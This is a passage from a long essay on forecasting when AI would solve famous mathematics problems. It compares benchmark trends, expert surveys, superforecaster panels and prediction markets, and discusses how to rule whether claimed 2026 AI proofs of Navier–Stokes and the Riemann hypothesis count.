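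AI benchmarks rarely last long enough to use the formula properly. MATH scores rose from 6.9% to nearly 95% in under four years, and FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to near the maximum in under two. A forecaster who wants a longer record has to join several benchmarks together and decide how their scores compare. The formula also describes costs, which can keep falling, while benchmark scores have a maximum. The technologies used to test it were chosen because they had clearly been improving. Farmer and Lafond found that sudden changes of trend in their data were too small and rare to ruin the forecasts, but a new training method in AI may cause a bigger break than any in the price of a product such as polystyrene.

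### Which score stands for a famous problem?

The weakest step in the method is deciding which FrontierMath score means that a system can solve a famous problem. Farmer and Lafond didn't need this step because they forecast costs, which, unlike benchmark scores, people care about for their own sake. Their formula therefore does not cover the error this step adds.

The answer to a Tier 4 problem is a single exact number, known to the person who set it and too long to guess, at some 20 digits or more. A famous open problem is a different kind of task, because it calls for a proof and nobody knows the answer yet. When GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, it had not solved any of the open problems Epoch also tested it on.

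Epoch collected those problems into another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, to bring the test closer to the milestone. At the end of July 2026 it had 50 problems, all unsolved when chosen, and a computer program can check a proposed solution to each. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the collection as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, because it includes failures as well as successes. The problems are graded by importance, and Epoch hopes to see later whether any solution needed new theory. According to Epoch, even the most impressive AI results up to July had applied known techniques.

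AI solutions have been hard to count. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture that two mathematicians had posed in 2019, but Epoch later dropped the problem because it judged it not notable enough. In August, Epoch recorded a problem about a symmetry group called M23 as solved by humans, because the mathematicians could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and reclassified several solutions. It suggested counting that label as AI when an analysis must classify each solution as AI or not, so a graph of AI solutions would have jumped that month even if no system had improved.

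For a second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem with a $300 budget, and accepted only proofs that passed a Lean checker. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

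One model scored 98% on one research-level benchmark and 3% on another at almost the same time. The requirement for a Lean proof explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

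Epoch published the 3% figure on 1 September. A week later, OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, which it produced with a different model and, by Willison's estimate, $6.5 million, about 20,000 times the $300 budget. A forecaster extending the benchmark results would have needed to know about both differences. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them.

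The price of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that prices may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year for one set of competition problems and 3.23-fold a year for another.

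Work that cost $6.5 million in September 2026 would cost $300 by early 2028 at the fastest of these rates and by early 2035 at the slowest. That gives a rough idea of when many people will be able to afford such an attempt, but not of when the first success will come, because the calculation starts from something AI can already do. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same work would have cost about $65 million in September 2025, but there is no reason to think that year's models could have found the proof at any price.

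### Could a forecaster have got 2026 from the trends?

Some evidence favours forecasting from trends over using base rates or surveys. At the start of 2026, a base rate taken from the Millennium problems gave about a 4% chance of a solution in any year, and the last big survey still pointed to 2050. But FrontierMath scores had risen from under 2% to about 25% in ten months, and the length of tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling two or three times a year. A forecaster who relied on these trends would have expected famous problems to be solved by the end of the 2030s, with a real chance of a solution in 2026.

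Most of the errors described here also came from expecting too little progress. Steinhardt's forecasters, Tao, the Manifold traders and Cotra all underestimated it, Cotra even after adjusting her forecast upwards from the trend. These cases may exaggerate the bias, because people are more likely to write about a surprise than about a forecast that was roughly right.

The argument against using these series to predict dates is that none of them showed what level AI would have to reach to solve a famous problem. When the researchers answered their survey in October 2023, FrontierMath and METR's chart did not exist, and MATH was among the best series available. Someone who assumed that an AI with a near-perfect MATH score could solve a famous problem would have predicted too early a date, since the score passed 94% at least 20 months before the Navier–Stokes proof. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a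 threshold of 50% would have given a date in the first half of 2026, and a threshold of 98% would have been almost exactly right. Nothing known in advance favoured 98% over 50%, or over the view that no exam score would ever be enough.

That objection is strong against anyone who claimed to know the year, but much weaker against using trends to decide how much probability to shift to earlier years. If a forecaster in early 2026 had tried every level that seemed reasonable on every available series, very few of the resulting dates would have been near 2050.

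Trends are less useful for predicting when AI will pose good questions or build new theory. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is also where benchmarks are easiest to build. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. A forecaster can't fit a curve to one result of zero, and the next few results will depend on what METR's staff find useful.

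## Superforecasters, expert panels and prediction platforms

Surveys, base rates and trends gave very different dates for the same milestone, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to decide how much to trust each. Several projects now ask carefully chosen people to make that judgment, and online platforms let anyone make it.

Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, whereas the organizers of the big surveys invited AI researchers because they had published papers, without checking whether they were good at forecasting. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first gave the name "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament run for an American intelligence research agency, and the company Good Judgment has since certified others. Superforecasters' record is mostly in geopolitics, so it may not carry over to AI.

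Unlike one-off surveys, panels also ask their members to write down their reasons, can repeat a question to see how opinions change, and can score everyone once the outcome is known. The written reasons help readers see whether two people who both said 20% interpreted the question the same way.

Prediction platforms rely on volunteers, who can revise their forecasts whenever they like. Metaculus combines these forecasts into one. Manifold is a play-money market where the price of a bet serves as the probability. A trader who thinks an event is likelier than its price implies can buy, and profits if the event happens.

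### Olympiad gold by 2025

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its 172 questions included some that the organizers could score within a few years, such as when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had also underestimated AI's performance on three benchmarks.

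| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but expecting fast progress did not help in every field. In the tournament's questions about climate technology, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate.

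The typical member of each group did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though predicting no change would have missed the Olympiad result.

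Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, made a public bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve and wanted a test that would come soon. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of a gold medal at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%.

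Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won, a reader who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, Christiano would gain much less, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome is only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later said that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so a reader could reasonably change their mind by less than this.

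Some readers objected that a gold medal was a poor test. A former jury member for another contest pointed out that software could already solve most Olympiad geometry problems, and that a specialized program might win gold in a year with enough such problems without being good at mathematics in general. Christiano shared some of this concern and separately forecast a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

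The 2025 models wrote general proofs in ordinary prose, so they did not need that kind of luck, but they failed to solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast about the gold medal was closer than Christiano's, though Christiano's other forecast held up. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

A reader also opened a Manifold market on the bet, and another reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was far above either man's forecast, and it turned out to be closer to the truth. The trader thought the bet was a bargain but disliked tying up play money for years when other markets would pay out sooner. All long-range markets have this problem. A price can stay wrong for a long time if traders can earn more by betting on next month's news, so the early price may have been closer to the truth by accident.

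### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Substantial assistance is much easier to achieve than the unaided solution that the 2023 survey asked about. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, the superforecasters' median was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%, and the public's answers were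 similar.

The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave a probability of 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more. For 2040, a quarter gave about 30% or less and another quarter gave about 81% or more. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof a week short of a year after the survey closed.

The median forecast for 2030 is close to what a forecaster would get by ignoring AI. If people kept solving Millennium problems at the rate they had since 2000, the chance that somebody would solve another between the survey and the end of 2030 would be 19%, rising to 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' forecast for 2040 was somewhat higher, at 60%, so the typical expert seems to have expected AI to matter mainly in the 2030s.

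This comparison is rough because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. Allowing for the delay lowers the 19% to about 13%. But many of the experts can't have allowed for it, because a quarter of them gave a chance of 20% or more for the end of 2027, and a proof would have had to be published within four months of the survey to count by then. The median therefore mixes forecasts of when AI would help find a proof with forecasts of when the institute would accept one.

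In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad medals, rising FrontierMath scores and computers' ability to check proofs. Those with low forecasts often cited the fact that only one Millennium problem had been solved in 25 years. One mathematician wrote that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while mathematicians can spend whole careers on a Millennium problem without solving it. Another panellist quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

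Many of the sceptics thought that a solution would need new concepts, which they doubted the AI of the time could produce. They may have been right about AI but wrong that new concepts were necessary. Nobody has yet shown that the 2026 proofs contain important new theory, and the Navier–Stokes problem may not have needed any. Experts can easily assume that a problem unsolved for ninety years is beyond existing ideas, even though nobody may have combined those ideas in the right way.

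Other sceptics expected AI to need an entirely different design from today's language models. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence against this view, since a large group of language-model agents produced it.

### How Dan Mayland reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2030 figure is about twice the median. He explained how he reached his forecasts in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute.

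He started with the wording of the question and soon found the Clay institute's two-year rule. Because of that rule, he could put the probability for the first date, 2027, at almost zero without judging how good AI was at mathematics. Most of the experts gave a higher probability, though they presumably knew more about AI than he did.

Mayland found the later dates harder to forecast. He thought the problems' long history was a reason for a low forecast, and he could not decide how much benchmark scores mattered. FrontierMath's hardest problems seemed closer to the Millennium problems than Olympiad problems did, but still far from them. He also worried that a problem that looked impossible to him might be fairly easy for a system with enough computing power.

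Mayland called a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "the biggest factor influencing my forecast". In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was well informed or just promoting the company. For his 2040 forecast, Mayland also thought there was a good chance that extremely powerful AI would exist by then, which might make the problems solvable.

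Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He could have believed too much hype or overestimated how hard the problems were for AI. Since DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and its tools would only improve, he thought his forecast was more likely to be too low than too high.

Mayland was less optimistic than the experts about driverless cars. He expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against the experts' median of 7.3%, because he thought regulation and manufacturing would slow them down. He could not fully explain why other superforecasters were so far below him on the Millennium problems, but suspected that some had never seen Hassabis's remark. LEAP's analysis of the written reasons fits his suspicion. People with high forecasts often mentioned the remark, while people with low ones mostly left it out or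 dismissed it as corporate talk.

### Was Hassabis right?

The year and a half from January 2025 ended in July 2026, and Hassabis's team had made progress by then. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had used AI to find singularities in equations related to Navier–Stokes, including unstable ones, which appear only under extremely precise conditions. Mathematicians expected any singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations themselves to be unstable.

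In June 2026, however, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the problem and pointed to a more human approach. On 26 August, Brown University (2026) said its mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who leads the work with DeepMind, was still looking for a solution. OpenAI released its proof on 8 September.

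Hassabis was off by about two months on when the problem would be solved, and he was wrong about who would solve it. Manifold traders had doubted his team, and the probability in the market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* fell from 22% in December 2025 to 13% in March 2026. The traders judged that one project sensibly, but anyone who took their estimate as the chance that AI would solve the problem would have badly misjudged it.

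It is hard to say how much credit Mayland deserves for trusting the remark. If Hassabis was confident because of what he knew about one project, the remark was right by luck, since the proof came from somewhere else. If he was confident because he had seen how quickly AI was improving at mathematics, the remark was good evidence and Mayland read it well. Both were probably partly true. The heads of AI companies also make many predictions, and people tend to remember the ones that came out nearly right.

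### Metaculus and the problem of small crowds

Metaculus had several questions about the Millennium problems before any of the 2026 solutions. The most popular was *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by the user isinlor (2020). *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve...* (2024) was the closest to the 2023 survey question, and it also requires the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

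| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | November 2025 | 230 | 38% |
| When will anyone solve the next one? | November 2025 | 61 | Median September 2031 |
| When will anyone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | November 2025 | 21 | Median December 2059 |
| When will AI solve one independently, with journal publication? | November 2025 | 20 | Median June 2035 |
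| The same question | June 2026 | 17 | Median December 2035 |

The forecast date for an independent AI solution moved six months later between November 2025 and June 2026. It should have moved earlier, because FrontierMath scores kept rising in those months and an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. It moved later probably because hardly anyone was paying attention. With 17 forecasters, the median can easily shift by half a year when a few leave or fail to update.

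The June forecast was also spread over a very wide range of dates, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, three and a half years away, and a 7.3% chance of one after 2070.

Other forecasters were much bolder that month. On 26 June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, showed a 23% chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium problem by December. It makes little sense for one company to be almost as likely to succeed in six months as all AI developers together in three and a half years. The stricter conditions on the Metaculus question explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

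Forecasts on these platforms can change quickly when enough people care about the question. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of general AI on platforms such as Metaculus have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. A specialized question about mathematics gets far less attention, so its date deserves less trust, even though it appears on the same website in the same format. For example, the Riemann forecast, which came from 21 people, was 33 years too late.

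### Forecasts for one year ahead

People forecast AI much better over a single year. In an AI Digest survey run at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would do by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organizers.

The survey's accuracy was partly luck. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled. The review's author had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, but later decided that he had read too much into o3.

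The forecasters were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but slightly too optimistic about a test of software repair. They underestimated AI at computer security, predicting a score of 62% when the result was 82%. Their worst miss was on the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

Many of the forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but for revenue only 57.7% did. The forecasters had more and better data on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the wider world, which may be why their FrontierMath ranges were better calibrated.

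The respondents were unusual in that most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That expectation does not seem to explain their accuracy, because those who held it did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected such machines later, though the difference could easily be chance.

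Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Someone can be good at predicting next year's test scores and still be wrong about what AI will do in twenty years, because the longer-range forecast depends on what those scores mean.

### Generalists, specialists and insiders

On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts clearly beat the superforecasters. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the questions were. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so based on that result alone, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the questions as independent. All four outcomes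 happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Someone who foresaw that would have done well on every question, so the right ratio is closer to 3.7 to 1.

The specialists' area of expertise also matters. Mathematicians had good reason to think the famous problems were hard, but several of them underestimated AI. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in early 2025 the number theorist Kevin Buzzard mocked the hype about AI "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026". It happened that November, though with a mathematician's help. Buzzard had seen no evidence of AI doing research mathematics by itself, which was true of the systems of the time, but he extrapolated from what they could do rather than from how fast they were changing.

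Insiders at AI companies have information that nobody else has, but their forecasts still differed. Hassabis expected a solution by mid-2026. OpenAI's staff did not expect their model to solve a Millennium problem in the week that it did.

Individual forecasters are no more consistent. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, but then badly underestimated the length of tasks AI could complete in 2026.

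LEAP's Millennium question can't settle which group forecasts better, because the medians for generalists, computer scientists and people working in industry were almost the same and any outcome would score them almost equally. It still looks like the best test available, since all three groups answered it at the same time. A better test will come in 2030, when another question from the 2022 tournament closes, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

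## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

In December 2026, three months after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's question about the Millennium problems was still unresolved. LEAP requires recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which had recognized no solution since Perelman's. The 2023 survey had no such condition, so its respondents could reasonably have considered the milestone reached in September.

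### The Clay institute's conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for a prize. A qualifying outlet must have published the solution, and at least two years must have passed since then. Mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, and it must answer the question in the problem's official description.

A qualifying outlet is normally a mathematics publication with a worldwide reputation, named editors and a published refereeing process. The institute may relax these requirements if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. To judge whether a solution is generally accepted, it may look at articles, books, conferences and awards related to it. If it then decides to examine the solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people. It gives no reasons for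 its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations private for fifty years.

The whole process can take much longer than two years. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in 2010. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the gap at seven years. By 2006 specialists were confident enough in the proof that Perelman was offered a Fields Medal, but a question about whether anyone would solve the problem by the end of that year would still have resolved "no" if it depended on the award.

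LEAP's question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no" for the same reason. Even if a journal had printed the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI released it, the two-year wait would have lasted until September 2028. The institute could change its rules in time, but it has shown no sign of wanting to.

The question about 2030 could also resolve "no". For a "yes", a journal would have to publish one of the two 2026 proofs by the end of 2028, and the institute would have to finish its examination in the time left. If recognition takes as long as it did for Perelman, the Navier–Stokes proof will not be recognized until 2033.

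### Two proofs under four wordings

The table applies four wordings to the two proofs, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Source of the wording | What it requires | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | AI can solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans" | Yes, unless managing the agents counts as input | No, because Alpöge guided the search |
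| LEAP | Clay recognizes a solution that AI found, or to which it made a contribution that would pass a test by five experts | Not yet, and not before September 2028 | Not yet, and there is no readable paper to publish |
| Metaculus | AI solves a problem "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed journal publishes its proof | Not yet, and the independence is open to argument | No, because Alpöge guided the search |
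| 2016 survey | AI can "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | No, because people chose the problem | No, because people chose the problem |

The wordings can't be ranked by difficulty. LEAP accepts substantial help from an AI but requires the Clay institute to recognize the result, while the 2023 survey requires the AI to work alone but doesn't require anyone to recognize the result.

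The 2016 wording includes "routinely", so a single proof could not satisfy it, however famous the problem. OpenAI's October release is better evidence on that point, but people chose its problems too.

The milestone, as worded in 2023, may have been reached without the Navier–Stokes proof. The wording covers any long-standing unsolved problem and gives the Millennium problems only as examples, so the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 would also qualify. Someone who thinks OpenAI's staff gave the agents too much help in September can therefore still conclude that AI had reached the milestone four months earlier.

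Terence Tao made a prediction that is much easier to resolve, because nobody has to decide how much of the work the AI did. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), he said that a team of humans and AI might prove the full Riemann hypothesis by 2050. That happened in November 2026.

### How much human help is too much?

The most common argument about whether a milestone has been reached is over how much the people involved contributed. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI writes that its staff's follow-up prompts "guided" the successful group of agents. Quanta Magazine describes "autonomous AI agents" under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the paper the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

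Each description is defensible, but they suggest different answers to the question of whether the agents worked "without more input from humans". Read literally, those words exclude any message from a person after the start, which seems too strict. Anthropic describes an eleven-day run in August in which Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but apart from a one-line statement of the theorem they "wrote no mathematics and no Lean". Most people would say Claude did that work by itself.

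A more sensible reading excludes only mathematical input from people. The Navier–Stokes proof meets that standard by OpenAI's account, because the later prompts drew on the agents' own results. The staff's decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result may still count as mathematical input, since judging which problem looks promising is part of a mathematician's job. But the 2023 survey required only that a leading laboratory could complete the task unaided within a year, and getting another agent to make that decision would probably take less time than that.

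Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was clearly mathematical. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge credits himself with the plan to combine two ideas. Claude was therefore not "operating independently", even though it may have done most of the work.

LEAP's test does not require dividing the work into shares. Five mathematicians who specialize in the field would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The last condition is hard to apply because it has no time limit. For example, people might have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI by 2200. If the experts consider only the next few years, the AI's contribution probably meets the condition, but the wording that the Forecasting Research Institute quotes does not include that limit.

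### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

According to Willison, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related fluid problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI later traced the rumour behind its own effort to them. The pair announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI acknowledges that they were the first to prove that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, but it claims priority for Navier–Stokes.

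Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions that contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public. It considers it unlikely, though possible, that its models benefited from records of how the pair used its products, with identifying details removed. It also points out that the two teams' proofs differ significantly.

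Most of this dispute would affect a forecast about which company would solve the problem first, but not one about when AI would solve it, since both teams relied on AI. The possible use of the drafts matters more, because it would be hard to call the model's proof independent if the model had learned from two mathematicians' unpublished work on the same problem. Outsiders can't check whether it did without access to the training data.

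Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a published method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that has a singularity. Their construction needed an irregular outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

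The Clay institute's rules allow it to name such predecessors in the citation or include them in the award. But the AI would still have solved the problem. Mathematicians say that Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, even though he relied on a method Richard Hamilton developed and turned down the prize partly because he thought Hamilton deserved as much credit.

A dispute over credit could still decide a forecasting question that wasn't meant to depend on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow it to award no prize if it cannot settle who deserves one. The institute might then accept that the Navier–Stokes problem is solved without paying anybody, and anyone resolving a question that requires the institute's "recognition" of a solution would have to decide whether that was enough. OpenAI's statement that it does not intend to claim the prize probably matters less, because the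 institute doesn't take applications.

### A proof nobody has read

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot quotes him calling it "some massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" A referee reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it.

The proof is still correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on a plain export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the library could not interfere. That should be enough to settle a question about whether AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

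A journal has a harder decision, because its referees normally judge a proof by following it. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is a partial precedent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that depended on long computer calculations. After several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything, and a leading journal published it in 2005. Hales and his colleagues completed a formal proof in 2014. Editors who accepted 99% certainty then could hardly object that the Riemann proof is less certain, but Hales's referees at least had an argument they could follow.

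Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the proof enormously, perhaps very soon, and plans to write a proper paper himself. A shorter proof would solve the journals' problem but make the Metaculus question harder to resolve, because the question requires a journal to publish the AI's own proof. If people cut 250,000 pages to 200 and replace half of the steps, it is no longer clear that the published proof is the AI's.

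OpenAI released a written Navier–Stokes proof alongside the Lean version, but the two may not match. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. A journal would send the written argument to referees, who could find a gap in it even though the theorem is true.

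### Strict rules or loose ones?

With strict rules, forecasters know what they are predicting. The superforecaster Dan Mayland warns that with a badly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The 2023 survey's organizers did not define "input" or name a judge, so two respondents who both gave 2050 may have had different events in mind.

LEAP's rules are flawed because the answer depends partly on how quickly journals and the Clay institute work. Anyone who later looks up the 2027 answer will find a "no" and could easily take it as evidence that AI had not helped solve a Millennium problem by then.

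Question writers can avoid much of this distortion by waiting for the institute's decision and then counting the problem as solved on the day the proof appeared. If the institute recognized the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033, the answer for 2027 would then correctly become "yes". However, forecasters would wait six years for their scores, and the writers would still need a final date after which they stopped waiting.

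A formal proof allows a faster ruling. A forecasting question that resolves when Lean accepts a proof of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have closed within a day of Alpöge's release. This works only for problems that have a vetted formal statement, and Lean's check does not establish who found the proof.

People may interpret "independently" differently, so it would be better to ask several questions about the human role. One could cover results that people and AI prove together, which would include the Riemann proof. Another could allow people to manage the agents but not to contribute mathematics, which would fit Navier–Stokes. A third could require a single prompt, and most of OpenAI's October results would qualify. The answers would depend on laboratories reporting what their staff did, ideally as precisely as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

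### When is a higher standard fair?

The Clay Mathematics Institute's statements in 2026 suggest that it may be changing its standard. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The 2018 rules require rigorous examination and general acceptance, but do not mention understanding.

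The Clay Mathematics Institute can reasonably say that it always wanted a proof to provide both certainty and understanding. Its *Navier-Stokes Equation* page, last changed in 2023, already included the statement that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". When the institute wrote its rules, mathematicians could hardly accept a difficult proof without some of them understanding it, so the institute had little reason to list understanding separately. Lean has made it possible to have certainty without understanding, so the institute now has to say which of the two it wanted.

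That defence applies to the prize but not to every forecast about AI. If AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, a 2023 prediction that it would not is wrong, even if nobody understands the proof yet. Understanding the proof is a separate milestone and should have its own forecasting question.

One test of a new requirement is whether the critic would apply it to a person. If a human mathematician had released 17 million lines of unexplained Lean code, the Clay Institute would presumably have asked for an explanation too. But someone who says the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count because it builds on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would also have to deny Perelman credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture, since he built on Hamilton's work. Dismissing the proof because it allows an outside force fails the test too, because the official problem has allowed one since 2000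 and a human solver could have used it.

People can also raise a standard honestly, after learning that the old one measured the wrong thing. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he concluded that chess needed less thought than he had believed. He was right to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, but his 1979 guess was still wrong. Forecasters can reasonably change the test for future forecasts, but it is evasive to use the new test to avoid admitting that an earlier forecast was wrong.

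Naming a problem in advance makes it harder to explain away an AI's success. After the earlier AI results, a sceptic could fairly ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that this explanation no longer works, because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. Those who named it did not usually say whether a mathematician could help the AI.

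## Scoring a forecast that spans decades

Once someone rules that a milestone has arrived, anyone can score the forecasts about it. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, the 2023 survey's median date of 2050 was 24 years too late. But a fair score also has to use the probabilities that respondents gave for earlier years.

### How wrong was the 2050 median?

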